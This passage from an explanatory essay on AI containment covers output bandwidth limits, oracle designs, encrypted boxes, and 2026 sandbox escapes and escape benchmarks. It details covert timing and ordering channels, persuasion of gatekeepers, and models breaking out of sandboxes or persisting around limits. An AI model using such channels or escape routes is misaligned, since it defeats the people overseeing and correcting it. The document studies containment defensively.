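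The leading developers have moved in that direction but have not adopted air gaps. OpenAI first changed its network so that one compromised task couldn't open a route to the internet by itself, according to SecurityWeek. After the September failure, it paused its most advanced training. It resumed that training on October 1 and announced later that month that the training and most testing would have no live internet access. Its models now practice on a stored copy of web pages. Anthropic also restricted live internet access in its internal tests in October and took some tests offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

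OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet", but these are still rules on a connected network. OpenAI acknowledges that the system isn't completely separate from outside networks, Diario TI reports, because the company needs some connections to run and monitor its experiments. After July, OpenAI kept links for measurements, logs and authentication (checking the identity of users and programs). Its own agents then gained limited internet access through flaws they found in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since repaired flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

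Cost is the main argument against going further. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said real air gaps would require research teams at data centers around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify this. Companies now spread their computing over many sites, and their researchers use it from elsewhere.

I think developers have a cheaper option between an air gap and a filtered connection. Measurements and logs only have to travel outward, so data diodes could carry them. Authentication needs replies, but a developer could run that service inside the barrier. Researchers would still need to start and correct experiments, and an inward diode could let them do so by sending in prepared jobs. The inward and outward diodes together would form a two-way path, but it would be much narrower than a general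 network connection, and staff could check each incoming job before releasing it.

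## How much can be allowed out of the container?

Even a container with perfect walls needs an opening for output, because a system that produces no output is useless. A data diode makes that opening one-way, but someone outside still reads the output and acts on it. Builders can limit how much the system sends, which questions it answers, and what anyone decrypts.

### Counting bits

When a system chooses its output from N possibilities, the output carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from 32 prepared messages carries at most five. This limit holds however clever the system is, because it can't choose an option outside the set.

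| What leaves the container | Bits | Time at one bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 1 | 1 second |
| An encryption key | 256 | About 4 minutes |
| A message of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | A little over 2 hours |
| A code change of 1,000 lines, 40 characters each | 320,000 | Almost 4 days |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | About 250,000 years |

A tight limit therefore stops theft of the model but not persuasion or instructions. A thousand characters is enough for an offer, a threat or a set of directions. The two-hour figure may be too high, because it allows eight bits per character. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. If the same message were compressed well, using a method someone outside could reverse, it would take less than 20 minutes to send.

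The limit also has to account for the number of recipients. A popular product might send out 10 megabytes of text per second, which adds up to a terabyte in about 28 hours, so its developer has to limit how much any one party can collect.

Counting bits doesn't measure how much depends on the answer. "Is this model safe to release?" takes one bit to answer, but a false "yes" could end containment.

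### Timing, order and wording

Ten yes/no answers carry 10 bits, not counting their timing. If the system can delay each answer and an observer can distinguish 1,024 arrival times, each answer has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 possible versions, or 11 bits, so ten answers carry 110 bits. People who read only the answers would miss 100 of those bits.

Releasing answers at fixed times removes the extra 100 bits but delays the answers. If the 1,024 moments are one second apart, each answer needs a slot of about 17 minutes, even if the system finishes in one minute. The container must also release something when no answer is ready, such as a default "no", because silence would be a third option and raise the total from 10 bits to almost 16. Random delays are a poor substitute for a schedule because, as Lampson noted, a message can get through noise. A schedule also doesn't stop leaks through radio waves,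 heat and other physical emissions.

Order can carry information too. Ten items can appear in about 3.6 million orders, which adds almost 22 bits unless the container sorts the list. Wording is much harder to control, because a system can phrase a report in countless ways. Babcock and colleagues suggested adding noise to outputs to destroy hidden messages, and controlling how people view them. They also wanted researchers to work out how much a system can communicate before its messages become complex enough for social engineering. That threshold probably depends on the reader and on what the system knows about them, so no single limit is likely to be safe for everyone.

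### Questions that people could answer themselves

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy proposed restricting the questions as well as the answers. Operators would ask only "safe questions", which people could in principle answer without the system. The researchers would write the possible answers in advance and shuffle them, so that an answer's position in the list couldn't serve as a prearranged signal.

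Suppose engineers have designed two batteries and ask an AI system which one to build. The system contributes one bit, its choice between their designs. Shuffling doesn't remove that bit, because the system still decides which battery they build. The drawback of this safety is that the system can only choose among ideas people have already had, though its choice may still save them years of testing.

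Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied a less restricted design, the *oracle*, in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*. An oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. They considered several ways to control one, including resetting it between questions so that it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. A reset also rules out follow-up questions and long projects, unless the operators supply the background again each time. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous, because it could pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or give answers whose effects eventually led to its release.

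### A short list of answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which at least one possible output would free the oracle, and the oracle prefers release to any other reward. An ordinary oracle would therefore always choose such an output.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that its builders believe are safe. The builders might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The list and the reward together define the question. For example, the list might contain n companies, and the reward might be (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the rank of the chosen company's shares after a week. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

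The oracle's only goal must be the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several safe answers. Two oracles could also split a message between them. Suppose the builders consider 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half, give the reward and shut down the first oracle before they start the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the oracles can cooperate to deliver a 10-bit message that neither could send alone. The method therefore works best for problems that split into small parts that can be checked separately, and many useful problems don't split this way.

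People's reactions to the answer can also change the outcome. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Some other questions are possible at extra cost. For example, to learn which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for both the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle based on the difference in their results.

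### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* can give long answers and is designed to have no reason to manipulate anyone. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* occurs, and no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

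If F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, a suitable reward is:

R = −I × (F − o)²

Here I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is always zero when someone reads the answer, so nothing a reader does can affect it. The oracle does best by answering with the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same idea with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

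Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have made a prediction of 10.5 come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle instead learned to predict what profits would be if no one saw its prediction. Its error fell to zero when its answers were erased, but not when people read them.

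A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it is useful as a warning, because people want to know about a disaster that will happen unless they act. It is less useful for finding out what will happen after they have read it. The oracle also needs real results when its answer is erased, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must still test the treatment without seeing the answer. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99%. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people follow the second one's advice.

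*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning, so real users never lose an answer.

These designs assume that the oracle's only goal is to maximize the reward its formula defines. Training a language model with that formula wouldn't prove that it has no other goals, and a system with another reason to escape could put anything in a long answer. A short list still gives some protection, because a single choice from 32 answers carries at most five bits, whatever the system's goals are. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the system can't manipulate the automatic scorer, so the scorer belongs to the trusted computing base.

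### The AI-box role-plays

Some of the evidence about how well people resist persuasion by a contained system comes from a game that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played an AI trying to talk its way out of a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep up a typed conversation for at least two hours but could refuse to open the box. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or favors in exchange for being let out.

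He won the first two games, which had small stakes. He then played three more for thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. In 2013, a forum member who writes as Tuxedage reported losing a game as the AI and later winning two. Neither published transcripts of these games.

Three wins in five games is consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the subject, not trained operators, and the most they could lose was money. Players may also be more likely to report wins than losses. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the experiments informal and the success rate surprisingly high, while Babcock and colleagues cite them as evidence that human factors make containment difficult.

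The games support the limited claim that text alone was sometimes enough for one person to change the mind of another who was supposed to refuse, but they can't be used to estimate how often real operators would fail. They also allowed far more communication than a strict limit would. A person who types 40 words a minute for two hours produces around 200,000 bits, whereas a limit of one bit per second would allow 7,200 bits in that time, or about 900 characters. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a gatekeeper would resist one short paragraph.

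### Running the system under encryption

The proposals so far limit what people read. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed making the system's other effects meaningless to outsiders too, including the heat and radio waves its computation produces. His method, a form of heavy containment, uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

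In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, the owner of the numbers 3 and 5 hides them by adding the secret numbers 40 and 25, which gives 43 and 30. A helper who sees only 43 and 30 adds them and gets 73. The owner subtracts 65, the sum of the secret numbers, and gets 8, the sum of 3 and 5. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports multiplication, and a computer can build any calculation from additions and multiplications of single bits.

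Christiano's scheme has these steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI system and all the data it needs with a public key. They keep the matching secret key well away from the computer that runs it.
2. The system runs in encrypted form and writes an encrypted answer. The operators then delete the system.
3. A checking program, also running under encryption, tests whether the answer meets a fixed standard.
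4. The operators decrypt one bit, which tells them whether the answer passed. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

In Christiano's main example, the answer is a new AI system and the test is whether it is provably friendly to people. If the new system passes, the operators run it under encryption and decrypt only its output.

Encryption guarantees that the contained system's execution has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". Anyone who could tell an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program of the same length would have broken the encryption. Running time reveals nothing either, because an encrypted program can't branch on encrypted data, so it has to compute every branch and run each loop to its maximum length.

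The system can still influence the bit that the operators decrypt, since it can refuse to give a valid answer. If several answers would pass, it can also influence people by choosing one of them. Christiano therefore suggests problems with a unique answer that a computer can check, such as listing the prime factors of a number in order of size. A mathematical proof is riskier because most theorems have many proofs, and a very long proof could carry billions of bits. If the operators ran a proof checker under encryption and decrypted only its verdict, they would learn that the theorem is true but not why.

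In the discussion under his post, Christiano said the scheme's weak point was the friendliness test, not the encryption. Another commenter thought it very unlikely that people could ever verify that an AI built by a hostile one was friendly unless they could already build a friendly AI themselves. This objection doesn't apply to the more modest use of the scheme, which is to solve problems whose answers can be checked.

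The secret key is another possible weakness because a computer that uses it may leak it through radio emissions. Christiano suggested running the computation that uses the key on a quantum computer, or destroying the key altogether. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) proposes a scheme that works only on quantum computers.

Encryption also prevents supervisors from reading the system's reasoning or running an ordinary tripwire without decrypting more than the scheme allows. An encrypted agent can't search the web or operate a tool, because someone would have to decrypt each request. The method suits a closed problem with all its data supplied in advance, unlike the work of a coding agent.

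Computing under encryption is also extremely slow. In August 2024, *FHE can't save us* estimated that it takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computing. A reply that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and four months. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* argues that special chips won't solve this, because the main problem is the number of extra operations. The low end of the range may have improved since 2024, but developers racing each other would find even a hundredfold slowdown hard to accept.

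### What the 2026 lattice results change

The guarantee also depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. Practical fully homomorphic encryption relies on problems about *lattices*, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The basic one is *learning with errors* (LWE). An attacker sees many equations of the form

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e ≡ b (mod q)

and has to find the secret numbers s₁ to sₙ. The symbol ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by q. The attacker knows b and all the a's, but not the small random error e, which is different in each equation. Without the errors, this would be school algebra. The errors are also part of the reason for the slowdown, because they grow with each operation and the computer has to keep reducing them. *Ring-LWE* and *module-LWE* speed things up by using equations with a repeating structure.

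On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that attacks this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 independent cryptographers according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, assessed it the same day. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the algorithm affects some variants of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured lattices and none that works without a quantum computer.

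The results therefore bear on the assumptions behind homomorphic encryption. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder says the efficient schemes, such as BFV and CKKS, rely on the affected kind of problem. He says GSW is unaffected because it relies on plain LWE, but it is very inefficient.

None of this makes an attack practical. The review group judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptographic standards based on structured lattices. A system running on ordinary servers also has no quantum computer, although an accomplice could keep a copy of the encrypted data and wait for one.

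However, part of the group's reassurance applies only to those standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by using more blocks of a fixed size, 256. The group found that quantum security grows much more slowly than expected when the blocks get larger. Homomorphic schemes normally get their strength from the size of a single block, which has thousands or tens of thousands of entries. The verdict on the standards doesn't establish whether such blocks are large enough for the new algorithm to outperform older attacks.

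IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The computation these attacks require grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They may matter more for containment because they run on ordinary computers, not quantum ones.

Builders could switch to plain LWE and accept an even greater slowdown. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. For ordinary encryption, the review group recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Hybrids are much harder to build for homomorphic encryption, because the practical schemes all depend on lattices and running one scheme inside another would multiply their slowdowns. Two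 slowdowns of 1,000 times would become one of a million.

Much of the evidence that lattice problems are hard comes from experts' failed attempts to solve them. An encrypted container for a strategically superior system works only if these problems are hard for that system too. The review group expects further improvements to the attack soon and has asked AI companies to disclose which cryptographic systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent trying.

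## How do AI developers build containment in 2026, and has it held?

AI developers build containment mostly from software sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls, because an agent that edits files and runs commands can't do its work if its output is limited to a short list of answers, and few users would wait hours for an encrypted reply. In Anthropic's products, the widely used layers have held so far, but the newer parts around them have failed several times. OpenAI's research systems have had more serious failures.

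### Three containers for one model

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) praised the account. He often complains that sandboxes are too poorly documented for anyone to know how far to trust them.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer, with human approval for exceptions | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
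| Cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Little delay, but the user has to understand commands | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| What stays exposed | Anthropic's servers and other customers' sessions, if the boundary fails | The project folder, and other readable files if data can get out | The shared folder, and whatever the allowed network destinations and outside tools can do |

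When Claude runs code in the chat product claude.ai, gVisor places a second kernel between the code and the server's own kernel, and the code's files disappear when the session ends. Nothing runs on the user's computer. As is usual for a cloud company, Anthropic's main concern here is to protect its own servers and keep customers isolated from each other.

Claude Code needs access to a developer's own files and tools. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved 93% of these requests, and their attention slipped within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. The agent rarely needs to ask for anything inside those limits, so requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

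The sandbox is also designed to let some commands run outside it. A process outside the sandbox decides whether it applies to each command, so a careless click can let a command run without it. Anthropic has since added a mode in which a second model makes many of these decisions. That model misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic treats it as an extra check inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

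Most Cowork users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. Saved passwords stay outside Cowork's virtual machine, which can access only Claude's settings and a folder that the user selects. The user can make the folder read-only or prevent Claude from deleting files in it.

At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to make exceptions. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the program that runs the agent outside and left only the agent's code execution inside. It also moved locally installed tool servers out, partly because they were hard to audit inside. Anthropic considers the first change's effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls which files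 and networks any code the agent runs can reach. Both changes loosened the container to remove an inconvenience, and Babcock and colleagues had expected in 2017 that inconvenience would create this pressure.

### Failures beside the strong parts

Anthropic's first lesson is that the parts it built itself were the weakest. It found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors dependable in all three products, but its own network proxy failed. Outside researchers also reported three flaws that made Claude Code act on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

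I interpret this lesson narrowly. An attacker who can get through a new proxy has no reason to attack the hypervisor, so the hypervisor's clean record in these products is partly due to the weaker proxy beside it. The five virtual machine escapes described earlier all became known after Anthropic published its account. In its developer documentation, Anthropic rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent only "with correct setup".

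The July failure at OpenAI qualifies this lesson, because the service that failed was another company's product, not custom code. However, that product was made to distribute software packages. How well a part contains an AI system seems to depend on whether engineers designed it as a security boundary and attackers then spent years testing it as one.

The second lesson concerns lists of permitted network destinations. A Cowork user's files left through Anthropic's own service, which was a permitted destination because the product needs it. Anthropic now thinks of permitting a destination as permitting every function it offers. To fix the problem, it added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that forwards requests to the service only if they carry a token issued to that machine. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.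 It should stop an outsider who has planted instructions in a file, but a system that had taken over the guest kernel could presumably get around it.

AI systems need limits on outbound network traffic even when the model is well behaved. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like routine work. Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only controls on files and the network would have helped.

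The third lesson is that isolating a model can also prevent security teams from monitoring it, as corporate teams found with Cowork. Anthropic advises other builders to plan early for this conflict. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor the model directly, and OpenAI now relies heavily on this.

### No single compromise may open the way out

In July 2026, models in OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes reached outside systems after a shared supporting service failed to contain them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, all connected with tests run by the security firm Irregular.

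OpenAI first paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon opened a narrower, safer path for running code, then decided which workloads could resume, one by one. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new requirements. Model-written code and any software that a model's output could compromise must run in stronger sandboxes. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent access rights, and began using its own models to attack its boundaries continuously.

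The most important requirement is that the contained system cannot reach the internet or other internal networks by compromising only one workload or supporting service. The design that failed in July would not have met this standard.

To check the rule, a builder assumes that the contained system controls one component, traces everything it could then reach, and repeats this for every component. This doesn't require predicting any particular attack. The rule doesn't cover a system that compromises two components, and a flaw that both share would count as one compromise in practice.

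Comparing the August requirements with the six properties that Babcock and colleagues asked for in 2016 shows where OpenAI put its effort:

| Required in 2016 | OpenAI's requirements of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Separation of risky workloads from the internet, with no single point of failure |
| Accurate logs | Better collection and monitoring of security logs, but no stated protection against tampering |
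| Reliable checks | Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above |
| Reproducible runs | Not mentioned |
| Secure reset | Not mentioned |
| Isolation between tests | Removal of vulnerable shared services and tighter boundaries between parts |

OpenAI was responding to an escape, so it makes sense that the gaps are in the properties that make test results trustworthy. The single-compromise rule, which isn't one of the six properties, is closer to what the 2017 guidelines called graceful degradation. It turns that rather vague aim into a requirement that an engineer can fail to meet.

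The monitoring begins with small detectors that check the model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. Under the 2017 guidelines, live supervision at that cost counts as medium containment, a step up from the light containment most developers have used.

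The incident only partly explains the expense. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. Work with Astra had to meet the strictest requirements, and much of it was still paused in mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

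The requirements did not prevent the September failure, in which the service for looking up internet addresses failed. That looks like the kind of single failure the rule forbids. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement the requirements, so the failure may be due more to the pace of implementation than to the rule itself.

### Eighteen software containers with known flaws

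The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford have measured how well models can escape from software containers, a common containment layer. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks. In each task, a model is placed in a container with a deliberate weakness and told to read a file on the host. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that runs them or its settings, and six in the kernel. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still contained.

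In the first results, from March 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts. They did well on weaknesses that an experienced professional could exploit in under half an hour, mostly configuration mistakes. They succeeded 40% of the time at the middle level of difficulty and never at the top two levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar.

The researchers soon had to update the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of about 90 attempts, and the sandbox had crashed in all 14. The newer models had 40 times as many tokens as the older ones, so the results overstate how much the models improved. For someone building a container, though, the token budget matters as much as the model, because a contained system may also have a lot of time.

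Marchand and colleagues counted the crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the attempt. But a crash ends the attempt only if someone investigates it. If the container just restarts, the AI system can try again.

These conditions favored the models. Every task contained a known flaw, escape was the stated goal, and no monitoring was in place, so the results don't measure how often a patched and carefully configured software container would fail. They do show that one known flaw is now enough for a model to escape, which makes the weeks between a flaw's announcement and its repair much more dangerous. Telling a model which flaw to look for made it faster at first and roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks. A public security announcement would give a contained system similar help if the system could read it.

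Models also found four unintended ways out, which the researchers had to close before the results were meaningful. They advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which regards a hypervisor as the bare minimum.

### A network built to resist attack

SandboxEscapeBench uses deliberately planted flaws. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route in. AISI took five months to build the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

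The goal was administrative control of the network's research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be far too high for reliable containment. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

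Several conditions helped the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- The models' own safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- The researchers had switched off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well inside nested virtual machines.
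- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onward.
- A setup error in a router let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work their way toward.

Other conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no internet access or human help, and the network had no careless users or neglected old machines, which attackers often exploit in real companies. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

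An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reached the milder conclusion that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, since "hardened" has no standard meaning and the router error made Zero Energy easier than planned. The institute intends to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from outside and inside it, which should show how much the error mattered.

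Zero Energy resembles the network that many containers sit in, though it isn't a container itself. A system that had broken out of its sandbox and virtual machine would next face similar accounts, internal servers and administrators' computers. The results suggest that builders shouldn't rely on an unmonitored network of this kind to stop the strongest models.

Containment may hold better when someone is watching. The fastest run took more than five hours, while OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, which leaves time for the 30-minute human check that follows. Models also seem to be worse at avoiding detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% on evasion, where it did almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The NCSC's Peter Haigh likewise warned against concluding that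 a model could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy had no such team, so its results don't show whether a model could.

### Scoring a sandbox

These tests measure models, but someone choosing a sandbox also needs to compare products. Makers use "sandbox" for anything from a virtual machine to a single read-only folder. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 by the developer georgebuilds, proposes a common score. It divides protection into seven areas, which it calls layers although they aren't nested.

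Each area gets a strength from 0 to 4. Zero means no protection, and 1 means a rule that the contained program can ignore. At 2, other software enforces the rule. At 3 the kernel does, and the program can't undo it. At 4, the thing to be protected doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all. A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely a user can adjust the rules. The first version covers 26 products. These are the strength scores for three of them, with a dash where the taxonomy lists no protection:

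| Area | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on processor, memory and disk use | 4 | – | – |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Passwords and keys | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Control of destructive actions | – | 2 | 3 |
| Logs and visibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

E2B runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, but an agent can read any keys the user puts in its machine. The taxonomy says the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and exposed keys gives a false sense of security. No product covers every area well, so the taxonomy recommends stacking products and scoring the combination in each area by its stronger product.

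That last rule gives no credit for a second barrier in the same area. In one of the author's examples, Claude Code combined with nono scores 3 in six areas and nothing in the seventh, the same as nono alone. The rule also ignores shared causes of failure, since one kernel flaw like Copy Fail could reduce all six scores together.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox. He couldn't score most of it because OpenAI named no isolation mechanism in its early disclosures and left out several areas. His best estimate for the network boundary was 2. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed if files, the network and keys all score at least 2, so by that estimate the boundary that failed would have met the network requirement.

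He also points out that the taxonomy has no score for what happens after a sandbox fails, or for how quickly a warning reaches a person. The second score would have mattered at OpenAI, where one team noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled an incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Nearly all the published scores come from reading documentation, although the project offers a program for testing a sandbox directly.

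### Bad building or a limit of sandboxes?

Coder's chief executive believes that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and that the real problem is how many sandboxes are badly built. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that none of the company's attacking agents has ever escaped, and credits seven independent layers of control. Both companies sell products in this area. A record without escapes is also hard to interpret without knowing how capable the agents were and how long they tried, and similar records elsewhere have ended abruptly when a better model arrived.

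Others think that careful building won't be enough. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux and software containers, argues that software containers don't provide containment, because the kernel they share has flaws, and that agents are already good at combining several flaws. The experts Alspach interviewed doubted that ordinary network restrictions could still contain the models with the strongest hacking skills. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July and considered it sound. A checklist of known problems wouldn't have revealed the sandbox's flaws, because nobody knew about them.

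Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "badly built". OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but it could have designed the container so that one such flaw wasn't enough to defeat it, as the 2017 guidelines advised and as it has since decided to do. In that sense the July container was badly built, and its failure doesn't show that sandboxing has reached a limit. The failure of a container that fully met the single-compromise rule would be better evidence of a limit, and no developer has reported such a failure.

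Some sandboxes may have had clean records because the models inside them didn't try to get around the limits. OpenAI observed that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox's limits, whereas a newer one often kept looking for ways around them. OpenAI also found that its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in tests like the one in July when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. That reduction is large and useful, but it depends on how the model is inclined to act, and containment is supposed to work even when a model is inclined to cause harm.

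I lean toward the builders' diagnosis of what went wrong in July, but I don't find it very reassuring. Specialists in escapes built SandboxEscapeBench and still left four unintended exits. The institute's network had a router error despite its makers' own checks and outside help. If experts regularly make such mistakes, then containers will normally have them, and a model that can search for them at a dollar an attempt will find many of those that remain.

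## Do general arguments show that a superior system cannot be contained?

The container failures in 2026 resulted from particular mistakes, which builders can in principle correct. Some authors claim more broadly that no container, however carefully built, could hold a system much more intelligent than its builders. If that is true, better layers can only delay an escape.

### What the halting problem rules out

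Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, present this claim as a mathematical proof. They start from the *halting problem*, the task of telling from a program and its input whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year may still stop the next day.

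Call the AI's program R and its input, the state of the world, D. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when R would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always answers correctly whether running R on D will harm people. They prove that no such procedure exists:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
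2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

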